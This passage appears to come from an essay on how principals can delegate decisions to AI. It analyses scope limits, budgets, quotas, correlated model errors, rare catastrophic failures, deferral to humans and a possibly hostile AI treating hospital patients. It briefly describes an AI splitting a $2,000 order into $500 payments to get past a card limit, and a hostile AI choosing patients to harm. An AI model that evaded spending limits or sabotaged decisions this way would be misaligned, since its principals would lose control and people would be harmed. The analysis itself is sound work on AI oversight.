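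A company could run the rule as an approval process. Headquarters draws a floor at random and announces it. The manager then either keeps the default or asks for more. Headquarters approves the request with a fixed probability, and if it does, the manager chooses freely within the interval. If the floor is 0.9, the manager asks only when θ is above about 0.15, because in weaker markets the default is closer to what the manager wants. The paper compares this to real firms that keep spending on a project low until it clears a hurdle, and then commit much larger sums.

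How much randomising helps depends on the bias:

| Bias b | Worst regret, best fixed rule | Worst regret, best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 (delegate fully) | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 (either) | 0.166 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 (don't delegate) | 0.239 |

The improvement from a lottery is substantial only when the bias is near 1/2, where headquarters would otherwise find it hardest to decide. At a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the improvement hardly justifies running one.

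The guaranteed figure of 0.166 is also only an average over headquarters' own random draws. In the simpler rule with two lists, one draw in three fixes the investment at 1/4. If the market then turns out to be excellent, the regret is 9/16, more than twice the worst regret under full delegation. The average would therefore not reassure someone who fears a single terrible result. The guarantee also fails if other people can see which list is in force and then bring the manager the problems for which that list works worst.

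For a principal with an AI, perhaps the most useful result is that headquarters doesn't need to know the manager's bias, b, exactly. If it knows only an upper limit on b, the rule designed for that limit still gives the best guarantee, because a less biased manager never causes more regret under the same rule. This is useful because an upper limit on an AI's misalignment is easier to defend than a point estimate.

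The model assumes that the delegate knows θ perfectly and never wants to invest less than headquarters does. An AI that was badly informed, or biased in an unknown direction, would need a different analysis. Knowing a little about the market can also change the best rule. In related work cited by He and colleagues, the principal knows the average of θ, and the best rule is an interval with no gap, sometimes with random limits.

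### Several decisions at once

Because an AI usually makes many decisions, the principal seems to have another safeguard, which is to limit how often the AI can make a given choice. Headquarters could allow large investments in at most three of a manager's ten branches. Claiming that one branch is in a strong market would then leave one fewer large investment for the others, which might need it. Wernerfelt's scheme of 20 objections in every 200 tasks works the same way, but it depends on knowing that about one task in ten is burdensome.

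McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, show that such links between decisions don't improve the guarantee when the principal knows nothing about the distribution of the problems. If the decisions are alike, headquarters does best by applying the rule for a single decision to each one separately. In the worst case, all the states move together. If all ten branches are in strong markets, a quota of three is far too low, and if all ten are in weak markets, it lets the manager overinvest in three of them. The ten decisions then amount to one decision made ten times, so the worst total regret is ten times the regret of one, or 1.66 when b is 1/2.

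The proof holds only if the decisions have the same structure. The direction of the bias and the scale of the amounts may vary between decisions, but the conflict between the two parties must otherwise be the same. If the conflict differs in other ways, McGovern and colleagues say linking the decisions might help. They cite earlier work by the economist Alex Frankel, in which linking does help a principal who knows the states are independent. A quota is therefore a sensible control for a firm with good records of how often its branches need large investments, but it is doubtful for a firm entering ten new markets at once.

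### A gain that one failure cancels

In these models, headquarters knows the largest investment that could be right, which lets it limit its losses. But some delegates can cause losses far larger than any they normally cause. Suppose that one repair decision in a million leads to a fire that costs the firm $40 million. The expected loss is $40 per job, which cancels the AI's saving. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need three million jobs without a fire to show with 95% confidence that the fire rate is no higher than one in a million, the rate at which the AI only breaks even.

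A firm's own experience with the AI would be misleading. A firm with 10,000 jobs a year would save $4 million over ten years and have a 90% chance of no fire in that time. Nine out of ten such firms would therefore conclude that the AI was a success, but the tenth would have a fire and lose about as much as all ten had saved.

The more decisions the firm makes, the more likely it is to have a fire. Over a million jobs, the average saving on ordinary repairs becomes very predictable, but the chance of at least one fire rises to 63%.

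Who bears the loss also matters. If the firm is worth $10 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so fires cost them an expected $10 per job and they still gain $30 by delegating. The remaining $30 of expected loss falls on neighbours, customers and creditors. Delegating can therefore be rational for a principal who counts only their own payoffs, even when it brings no benefit overall.

### Errors that every copy shares

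People who delegate many small decisions often rely on good and bad results averaging out. This works well if the errors are independent. A hundred human repair managers would have different blind spots, but an AI that handles 10,000 jobs applies the same model to all of them, so a single fault, such as misreading a new type of sensor, can spoil thousands of decisions at once.

Suppose each of n decisions has a result with standard deviation σ, and any two results have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average result is

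σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so the standard deviation of the average never falls below σ × √ρ, however many decisions there are.

With evenly spread prices, the difference between the AI's result and the manager's has an average of $40 per job and a standard deviation of about $268. Over 10,000 jobs, the effect of correlation is as follows:

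| Correlation between jobs | Standard deviation of the average saving | Number of independent jobs with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.70 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | $27 | 99 |
| 0.05 | $60 | 20 |

If errors are independent, the firm is practically certain to save money. But if their correlation is only 0.05 and the average roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a one in four chance that the firm would have done better without the AI.

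Using AIs from different companies may not fully solve this, because their errors can overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, with more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors with other accurate models, whichever company made them. A principal who buys the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than the number of suppliers suggests.

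Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

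This correlation overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models were forecasting the same outcomes. Two ideal forecasters would give the same forecasts, so their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake. Unpredictable events can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people on the forecasting website that supplied the questions had about half the models' Brier score (lower is better). The models were from around 2024, and newer ones may differ.

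*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a related difficulty with measuring agreement. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on the same ones even when nothing else connects them, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. This matters to anyone who wants to blame the models' shared training, but it matters less to a principal, who suffers the same loss whether two AIs fail together because of their training or because the case was hard.

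Shared errors are most dangerous when one AI checks another. Suppose an AI and its checker each miss 1% of hazards. Both miss the same hazard once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but about once in 200 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting suppliers is a poor way to judge such a safeguard, and that an auditor should test how the particular models behave together.

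Separate principals can also make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable, but a good candidate whom one model misjudges is less likely to find a firm whose model disagrees.

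The expected saving is still $40 per job whatever the correlation ρ, so a principal who values each dollar equally can ignore ρ. It matters if the principal considers one very large loss worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

### Samuelson's bet

Most principals do feel that way about large enough losses, and some hope to escape the problem by delegating more decisions. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a coin bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. The colleague reasoned that the law of averages would make a profit almost certain over 100 tosses.

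The colleague was right about the odds. The chance of losing money over 100 tosses is less than one in 2,000. But the largest possible loss is now $10,000, and Samuelson thought it was a mistake to accept the series while refusing a single bet. If, after 99 tosses, the colleague would refuse one more bet however much they had won or lost, then agreeing to 100 bets is worse than agreeing to 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

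A firm that won't let an AI conduct one large negotiation, because a bad result would hurt too much, therefore can't justify handing over a hundred just by saying the results will average out. The argument holds only if the bets are independent, the person maximises *expected utility* (the average value of the outcomes to them), and they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. In a footnote, Samuelson accepts that a long series might be worth taking if the person would accept single bets once they were richer.

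Later economists disputed how often this exception arises. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argued that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with maximising expected utility. According to *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024), Ross's result requires a limit on how bad losses can be for the person and no limit on how good gains can be. Bankruptcy can limit the losses of a firm's owners, but not those of its creditors.

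Whelan examined people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, which is a standard assumption in economics. Such people generally need more wealth to accept more bets. For example, someone who values wealth W at −1/W needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. With $420, this person should take one bet but refuse two, which is the opposite of what the colleague wanted.

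Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Having more bets or more people involved makes a risk safer when it divides the risk into smaller parts. For example, an insurance company is safer for each owner when more owners share the risk of the same ships. The repair firm's ordinary jobs are bets of this kind, since each is tiny compared with the value of the firm. But dividing a risk works only if the parts can fail separately. A hundred small decisions by the same AI can amount to one large bet if a single fault would spoil them all.

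### Does the expectation already include disasters?

A defender of expected payoff can reply that this doesn't require a new rule. If ruin is worse than the money lost, the principal should give it a larger negative payoff and multiply by its probability as usual. Refusing every delegate that might cause a disaster would be absurd, because the manager might cause one too. If the manager's decisions also started a fire once in a million jobs, the risk of fire would be no reason to prefer the manager to the AI.

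This reply is right in principle, but it makes the decision depend on a number that the firm doesn't have. If the manager never causes a fire, the result is as follows:

| The AI causes a fire once in | Expected loss per job | Saving per job after fires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million jobs | $4 | $36 |
| 1 million jobs | $40 | $0 |
| 100,000 jobs | $400 | −$360 |

A rough estimate of repair prices was enough to decide whether to delegate, but the estimate of the fire rate has to be more precise, because an error by a factor of ten can turn a good decision into a terrible one. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risks from the most advanced AI, cites the complaint that machine learning has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk. It also repeats the warning that nobody can fully anticipate before release how a model will interact with a complex environment.

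Even with minimax regret, the firm has to justify an upper limit on the fire rate. Suppose it is sure only that the rate is below that limit. If it refuses to delegate, its largest possible regret is $40 per job, in case there would have been no fires. If it delegates, its largest regret is the expected loss per job at the limit minus $40. Delegating is better by this rule only if the limit is below two in a million. With a limit of one in 100,000, the firm could delegate a random tenth of its jobs and reduce its largest regret to $36 per job, but any of those jobs could still start a fire.

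Researchers have made some progress on estimating rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each test question's chance of producing a harmful response, even if none has yet, and extrapolates from the highest chances to much larger numbers of questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a developer may test thousands or millions of inputs, while users later supply billions. It trains models so that such forecasts become more accurate, with little or no loss of safety or performance on their main task.

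*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when a system is safe enough to release. The developer keeps testing, and counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not handle it. The procedure aims to limit the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, which the developer can do even if they can't list the failures in advance.

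These methods still need test inputs that resemble those the AI will receive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that forecasts tend to be too low when the AI encounters a rare kind of input in real use that was missing from the tests. The procedure for unknown failures assumes that the distribution of inputs is fixed, which is doubtful if customers and competitors adapt to the AI. A principal who doesn't know the problem distribution will therefore also struggle to estimate the chance of ruin.

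It may be easier to reduce the size of the loss than to measure its probability. If the firm could cap the loss from any single decision at $400,000, the AI would break even at one such failure in 10,000 jobs instead of one in a million. Showing that the failure rate was no higher than that would then take about 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of three million.

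## Which limits on the AI's authority should be set in advance?

A *scope limit* is a restriction, set in advance, on which problems or actions the delegate may decide. One example is a cap on the loss from any single decision. A principal who can set such limits rarely has to choose between delegating everything and delegating nothing. Since the 1970s, economists have studied where to set these limits, mostly for human delegates.

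### Keeping the cheapest and dearest repairs

When repair costs are evenly spread, average regret is 0.085 if the overconfident repair AI decides every job and 0.125 if the manager does. If the firm lets the AI decide only jobs with a repair cost c between 0.2 and 0.8, and the manager decides the rest, average regret falls to 0.08. The AI's regret is 0.1 on three fifths of the jobs, which contributes 0.06, and the manager's regret averages 0.05 on the other two fifths, which contributes 0.02.

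The manager could instead look at every job and correct the AI's forecast, reading "90%" as 80% and "10%" as 20%. The average regret is again 0.08, because the correction changes the decision only on jobs priced between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9, where it leads to the choice the manager would have made without the AI. If a breakdown costs $1,000, correcting every forecast is worth $5 per job compared with full delegation but nothing compared with the limited rule, even before counting the manager's time.

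The limits don't have to be exact. If the firm set them at $150 and $850 instead of $200 and $800, it would still gain $3.75 of the $5. But limits that are too tight waste the AI's information. If the AI decided only on jobs between $300 and $700, the firm would do no better than with no limits.

The limits also protect the firm from the contractor who quotes $890 for every job, since that quote now goes to the manager, who turns it down. A contractor who knew the limits could quote $799. At that price, the AI's decisions cost the firm $499.50 per machine on average, just under the $500 it would cost to leave every machine alone. The limit is set at the price where the AI and the manager do equally well, so it makes little difference which of them decides a job priced close to it.

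Limits are more valuable when the AI is misaligned. With no limits, an AI that treats every repair as 0.2 cheaper than it is has an average regret of 0.0925. Letting it decide only on repairs with middle prices reduces this to 0.0825, which is twice the improvement for the unbiased AI. This limit also raises the largest bias at which delegation is worthwhile from 0.47 to 0.52.

### A cap on a biased delegate

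If the company entering a new market knows how common each kind of market is, a cap on investments can help a lot. The economist Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) sets out the standard version.

As before, the local manager wants to invest b more than the right amount θ, and an investment of a has a regret of (a − θ)². Here θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and b is at most 1/2. Suppose headquarters forbids any investment above k. When θ is below k − b, the manager invests θ + b, and the regret is b². When θ is higher, the manager invests k. The expected regret is therefore

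(k − b) × b² + [(1 − k)³ + b³] / 3,

where the first term comes from the markets in which the manager chooses freely and the second from those in which the cap binds. The derivative with respect to k is b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. Substituting this cap into the formula gives an expected regret of

b² − 4b³/3.

Ball and Gao give a condition that explains the result. The best cap is the investment that headquarters would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. When b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and it binds in markets where θ is above 0.6. The average θ in those markets is also 0.8.

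| Bias b | Regret with no cap | Regret with the best cap | Regret if headquarters always invests 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

With no cap, headquarters should refuse to delegate once the bias exceeds about 0.29. With the best cap, delegating is worthwhile for any bias below 1/2. Headquarters doesn't need to know the bias precisely to set a useful cap. If it sets the cap at 0.8 and the manager's bias turns out to be 0.3, the expected regret is 0.057, close to the 0.054 that the best cap would give. A cap does worse than no cap only if headquarters sets it for a bias more than twice the real one.

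Holmström proved that when every state is equally likely, no other set of permitted investments does better than allowing everything up to this cap. Later economists extended the result to many other distributions. In Ball and Gao's version, where the bias is constant, the result holds as long as the probability density doesn't fall too steeply as θ rises. Otherwise, it may help to also forbid a middle range of investments.

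The best limit changes if the delegate has to find out θ through its own effort. Ball and Gao show that headquarters may then do better to forbid the choice an uninformed manager would make, because this makes staying uninformed less attractive. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, suggest choosing a different delegate instead. Suppose a president is 90% sure which of two policies is right, the right policy is worth 1, and finding out for certain would take a minister effort worth 0.3. A minister who is also 90% sure would gain only 0.1 by finding out, so wouldn't do the research. A minister who thinks either policy equally likely to be right would gain 0.5, so would do it. Ilinov and colleagues find that, in a wider class of problems, picking a suitably uncertain delegate typically does better than restricting the delegate's options. Both results assume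 that the delegate dislikes effort, so they apply to an AI only if something like a penalty for long computations has given it a similar reason to do less work.

### An AI that may be hostile

Headquarters needs at least a rough idea of the manager's bias to set a good cap. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a principal who knows much less. The AI's goals may be exactly the same as the principal's or exactly the opposite, and the principal does not know how likely either case is.

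In the main example, a hospital decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and no treatment is worth 0. The hospital knows the success rate in each age group, but only the AI knows how other information about a patient, such as a scan, relates to success. The hospital can limit the AI by fixing the share of each group that it must treat and by restricting the information it sees. The hospital judges each arrangement by a weighted average of the best-case and worst-case payoffs.

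In a group of 900 patients, treatment would benefit 400 and fail for 500. If the AI sees everything and must treat exactly 400 patients, an aligned AI picks the right 400 and gains 400, while a hostile AI picks 400 of the 500 whose treatment would fail and loses 400. Requiring the AI to treat only 100 patients would reduce both figures to 100. Every patient the AI may treat adds as much to the worst-case loss as to the best-case gain, so a hospital that gives the worst case more than half the weight should treat nobody. Fudenberg and Liang therefore warn against relying on treatment rates alone. Fixing the rate still has some value, because a hostile AI could otherwise treat all 500 patients whose treatment would fail.

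Restricting the information can improve the exchange. Suppose the AI sees only information that can show that a patient will certainly benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. This also limits how many patients an aligned AI can pick out. If it identifies 150 patients who are certain to benefit, the other 750 include 250 who would, which is exactly one third. It can't identify any more without pushing the rest below the floor. The hospital therefore has it treat 150 patients:

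| Information the AI sees | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Score if the worst case has a weight of 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Nothing that puts a patient's chance below 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |
| No use of the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case under the restriction, a third of the 150 treatments still work, so the hospital gains 50 and loses 100, a net loss of 50. It now risks losing 1 for every 3 it might gain. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, delegating under the restriction is the best arrangement available.

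The restriction is one-sided because, without the AI, the hospital would treat nobody in this group. An aligned AI helps by finding patients who will benefit, so the hospital should let it see evidence of benefit. Evidence of harm mostly helps a hostile AI choose its victims. In a group where most patients benefit, the hospital would treat everybody by default, and an aligned AI helps by finding the few to leave out. For that group, the hospital should allow evidence that treatment will fail and restrict evidence that it will succeed, because a hostile AI could use evidence of success to deny treatment to the patients who need it most.

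As the hospital gives the worst case less weight, it should start using the AI in groups with a success rate near one half. The floor on a patient's chance can't be higher than the group's average. In a group with a success rate of 10%, even the tightest useful restriction lets a hostile AI pick patients whose treatment will fail about nine times in ten. In a group with a success rate of 4/9, the hospital can raise the floor until even the worst choice of patients does only slightly more harm than good. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas imply the following limits for their three age groups:

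| Age group | Success rate | Most the hospital can gain in the best case per 1 lost in the worst | Weight on the worst case above which it should not use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 | 90% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 1.25 | 56% |

(The hospital gets close to the ratios in the third column only by letting the AI decide for very few patients.)

Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital would never do better than under their arrangement by asking the AI for probabilities and treating everyone whose reported chance is above one half. This is because a hostile AI could then influence how many patients the hospital treats as well as which ones.

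The hospital has to know how much its information could reveal, which is difficult in practice. Fudenberg and Liang assume that it can find or construct data with any bounds it likes, and they leave deriving the bounds from real data to later work. A capable AI may extract far more from a page of clinical notes than the hospital expects, in which case the floor of one third would not hold. Fudenberg and Liang also consider only an AI that is completely aligned or completely hostile. Real misalignment is usually partial, so these limits probably make more sense for a principal who has a specific reason to fear sabotage than for one whose AI is merely biased toward repairs.

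### Budgets, rankings and quotas

A principal who knows the distribution of problems but not the AI's aims can also set limits on many decisions as a group. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the rules that give the principal the highest payoff with the worst delegate it might have. Under these rules, every delegate the principal thinks possible acts as if it shared the principal's aims.

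A *budget* is the simplest to explain. Suppose a manager has N branches, and headquarters allows any investments that average 1/2. For one branch, the manager's own loss is

(a − θ − b)² = (a − θ)² − 2b × (a − θ) + b².

When we add this up over all the branches, the budget fixes the sum of the investments a, so the manager's choices can't affect the terms that contain b. The manager therefore minimises the sum of (a − θ)², which is what headquarters wants. For example, if the right investments in three branches are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the budget is 1.5, the manager will invest 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whatever the size or direction of the bias.

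The remaining error comes from the budget being slightly wrong for the branches that happen to arise, and it shrinks as their number grows. If the right investments are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the formulas in the 2011 version of *Aligned Delegation* lead to these figures for expected regret per decision:

| Number of decisions | Budget, delegate sees every case first | Budget, cases arrive one at a time | Ranking |
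|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The best cap for a manager with a known bias of 0.2 has an expected regret of 0.029 per decision. A budget does better when there are at least three decisions if the manager sees every case before deciding any, or at least eight if the cases arrive one at a time, as they usually do for an AI agent. Unlike the cap, the budget doesn't require headquarters to know the bias.

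However, a budget works only if the delegate's bias is the same in every case. A manager who liked to treat all branches alike could invest 1/2 in each and stay within the budget. If headquarters is unsure whether the bias is constant, it can ask the manager for a *ranking* of the branches from weakest to strongest and assign a fixed investment to each place in the ranking. Any manager who agrees that stronger branches should get more will rank them honestly. When cases arrive one at a time, headquarters can instead set a *quota*, a list of investments, each of which the manager must use exactly once.

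If headquarters knows at least the direction of the manager's bias, it can cap average spending and let the manager spend less. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, finds that such caps can be optimal when biases are constant, and that more general caps come close to the ideal when there are many independent decisions. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, apply similar reasoning to a delegate whose tradeoffs are unknown, such as a hotel AI that might give too much weight to filling rooms and too little to their price.

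Quotas need a good estimate of how often each kind of problem will occur. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates the errors when a doctor must prescribe three drugs to 200 patients in fixed proportions that are right for the population. Any 200 patients will differ somewhat from the average, so some may get the wrong drug, but at most 10% are expected to. If the quota also underestimates the need for one drug by a percentage point, less than another 2% of prescriptions will be wrong, and treating more patients won't remove that error.

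A quota that is wrong about one branch can cause wrong investments in several, because one forced change leads to others. Suppose two branches are weak and one is middling, but the quota requires one small, one medium and one large investment. The manager could give the large investment to a weak branch and get the other two right. But a manager who thinks large investments do more good in better markets will give the large one to the middling branch and the medium one to a weak branch, so two of the three will be wrong. Replacing the quota with a range doesn't solve the problem, since a biased manager can choose whichever end it prefers.

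### Passing hard cases to a person

A scope limit can also depend on how sure the AI is. In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel studied this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and it is now a large research field. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), these systems typically give people the cases the systems are most uncertain about.

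Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases the AI should pass to a person, because it leaves out what a mistake would cost. Suppose the repair firm has an engineer who can always tell whether a machine will fail, and an inspection costs $60. When a repair costs $250, the AI repairs machines marked "90%" and leaves those marked "10%". It is equally sure of both, so a rule based on its confidence would treat them alike. It is also wrong about a fifth of each. A mistake about a "90%" machine wastes $250, so the expected loss is $50, less than the price of an inspection. A mistake about a "10%" machine loses $750, the difference between the cost of a breakdown and the cost of a repair. The expected loss is $150, so the firm gains an average of $90 by sending the engineer.

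The limits should also account for the engineer's workload. If the engineer gets tired and starts to misjudge one machine in ten, the gain from inspecting that "10%" machine falls from $90 to $55, and other inspections stop being worthwhile. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* assumes that people improve as they warm up and get worse as they tire, whereas earlier methods assumed that their performance stays constant. Its method accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with language models that pass cases to overloaded experts. A principal should therefore limit both the number and the kind of cases the AI can pass on. When the engineer is busy, the AI should send only the machines where an inspection would save the most.

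Having the final say may also affect how hard people work. In the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a person and an AI both look for a good project. If the AI has authority, the person's findings count only when the AI finds nothing. In a simple version, suppose the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its choice gives the person half the satisfaction of their own favourite. The person then puts in enough effort to succeed 60% of the time if they have the final say, but only 20% of the time if the AI has it. The principal may still do better to give the AI authority, but shouldn't assume that the person will be as careful with the leftover cases as they were when they decided everything. (Whether real people handle such cases well is a question for experiments.)

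### Recognising and enforcing the boundary

These limits help only if a person or program can tell whether a problem falls within them when it arrives. Athey and colleagues point out that authority can depend on facts that everyone involved observes. A repair price is such a fact. It is less clear whether a refund claim is "disputed", and whether an email could ruin a business relationship may become clear only after the AI has sent it.

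Some sorting errors are tolerable. If room prices and refund claims are equally common, the hotel earns $75 per decision when the AI sets the prices and the manager settles the refunds. Sending a price to the manager by mistake loses $40, and sending a refund to the AI loses $20. If a share m of each kind goes the wrong way, the hotel earns

75 − 30 × m

dollars per decision. This is more than the $65 from delegating everything as long as fewer than a third of the cases go astray.

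A limit meant to prevent disasters has to be much more reliable. Suppose an AI earns $2 more per decision than its principal on ordinary cases, but one case in a thousand is dangerous, and the AI loses $10,000 on each of those. Without a limit, delegating loses about $8 per decision. Suppose an automated check, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, sends the principal anything that looks dangerous, along with 1% of the ordinary cases by mistake. If the check catches 95% of the dangerous cases, delegating gains about $1.48 per decision. If it catches only 75%, delegating loses 52 cents. The check has to catch just over 80% of the dangerous cases to break even, and the principal has to show that it does so on the cases that will actually arise.

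A limit is easier to enforce if it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. For example, a payment card that declines any charge over $500 doesn't rely on the AI to follow an instruction. But an AI trying to place a $2,000 order can still split it into four payments of $500, perhaps only because the first attempt failed and not to evade the rule. The principal therefore needs a limit on total spending too.

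Problems of a new kind, which could make up about 6% of the hotel's future requests, are the hardest to assign. If the hotel lists what the AI may not do, the AI will decide all of these. If it lists what the AI may do, they will go to the manager, who will have more work but won't be relying on an untested delegate. A list of what the AI may do is usually better when a single mistake could be serious, and a list of what it may not do is usually better when mistakes do little harm and the manager's time is valuable.

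*Acceptable Misalignment (2026)* argues that using every available safety measure is not by itself a reason to accept the remaining risk. That risk must be limited and justified, and its assessment must stay open to revision. Scope limits can help contain the risk, but they need revising too. If the repair firm's supplier corrected the AI's overconfidence, the firm would no longer gain anything by deciding on the cheapest and most expensive repairs itself. If a new version were more overconfident but sorted the machines equally well, the old limits of $200 and $800 would still be right. If it sorted them less accurately, the firm would have to narrow the range of repairs left to the AI.

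## Do people do better by choosing in advance or by judging each case?

A principal who keeps the right to overrule an AI can correct its bad decisions but also spoil its good ones. In theory, this right never hurts somebody who uses information well. Studies of judges, hiring managers and programmers give some evidence of how well people use the right in practice. Fewer experiments have studied people who have to choose a delegate, or write its instructions, in advance.

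### When an exception pays

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for making exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Meehl still thought that people should seldom overrule a formula, because they tend to see exceptions where there are none.

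Other psychologists thought they could learn little about a particular patient from statistics about groups. Gordon Allport objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right if somebody knows more about the delinquent, but the extra knowledge has to be good. Suppose a formula predicts that 100 such delinquents will all reoffend, and is right about 80 of them. A psychologist makes exceptions for 20. If the psychologist in effect picks them at random, only four of the 20 will stay out of trouble, and the psychologist will be right about 68 of the 100. The psychologist has to be right about ten of the 20 exceptions just to match the formula.

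An exception needs less evidence when it might prevent the more expensive mistake. If a $250 repair would prevent a $1,000 breakdown, the repair is worthwhile when the machine's chance of failure is above 25%. A machine that the AI marks "10%" has a 20% chance of failure, so the repair firm's manager should repair it if some further fact, such as a faint smell of burning, raises that chance above 25%. A machine marked "90%" has an 80% chance of failure, so a fact would have to lower that chance below 25% to justify leaving the machine alone.

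Statistical formulas tend to predict somewhat more accurately than people working without them. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies that compared mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. In the studies that met their strictest criteria, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate, though the gap varied with the kind of prediction and the information available. But these studies tested practitioners and formulas separately, and someone who sees the formula's prediction and can overrule it might do better than either.

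### How often people improve on the formula

Bail judges in many American courts are in this position. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 of them in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

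A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they want to release more people. To measure skill separately from that preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 85%, for example, the algorithm released the 85% it rated least risky.

The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers therefore used the results of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. Without this estimate, the data would have been consistent with anything from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. The findings were similar when the researchers made the estimate in other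 ways.

On average, the judges' exceptions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their exceptions at random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm.

These figures assess judges only on misconduct, the one factor the law allowed them to consider. A judge who also tried to keep parents with their children would look less skilled than they were. But the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so hidden aims like this are a less likely explanation. The judges also had little time to discover anything like a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges who talked to defendants for longer might have learned more.

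### What the better judges knew

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They seem to have made better use of facts it left out. In a survey about when they imposed monetary bail, they put more weight on mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

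Less skilled judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits Meehl's worry that people can mistake a vivid fact for a broken leg.

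A court would ideally let the best tenth of its judges make exceptions and have the rest follow the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify that tenth. The best judges were similar to the rest in experience, politics and demographics, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise to show who was good. A firm deciding which managers may overrule an AI will often have fewer cases per manager.

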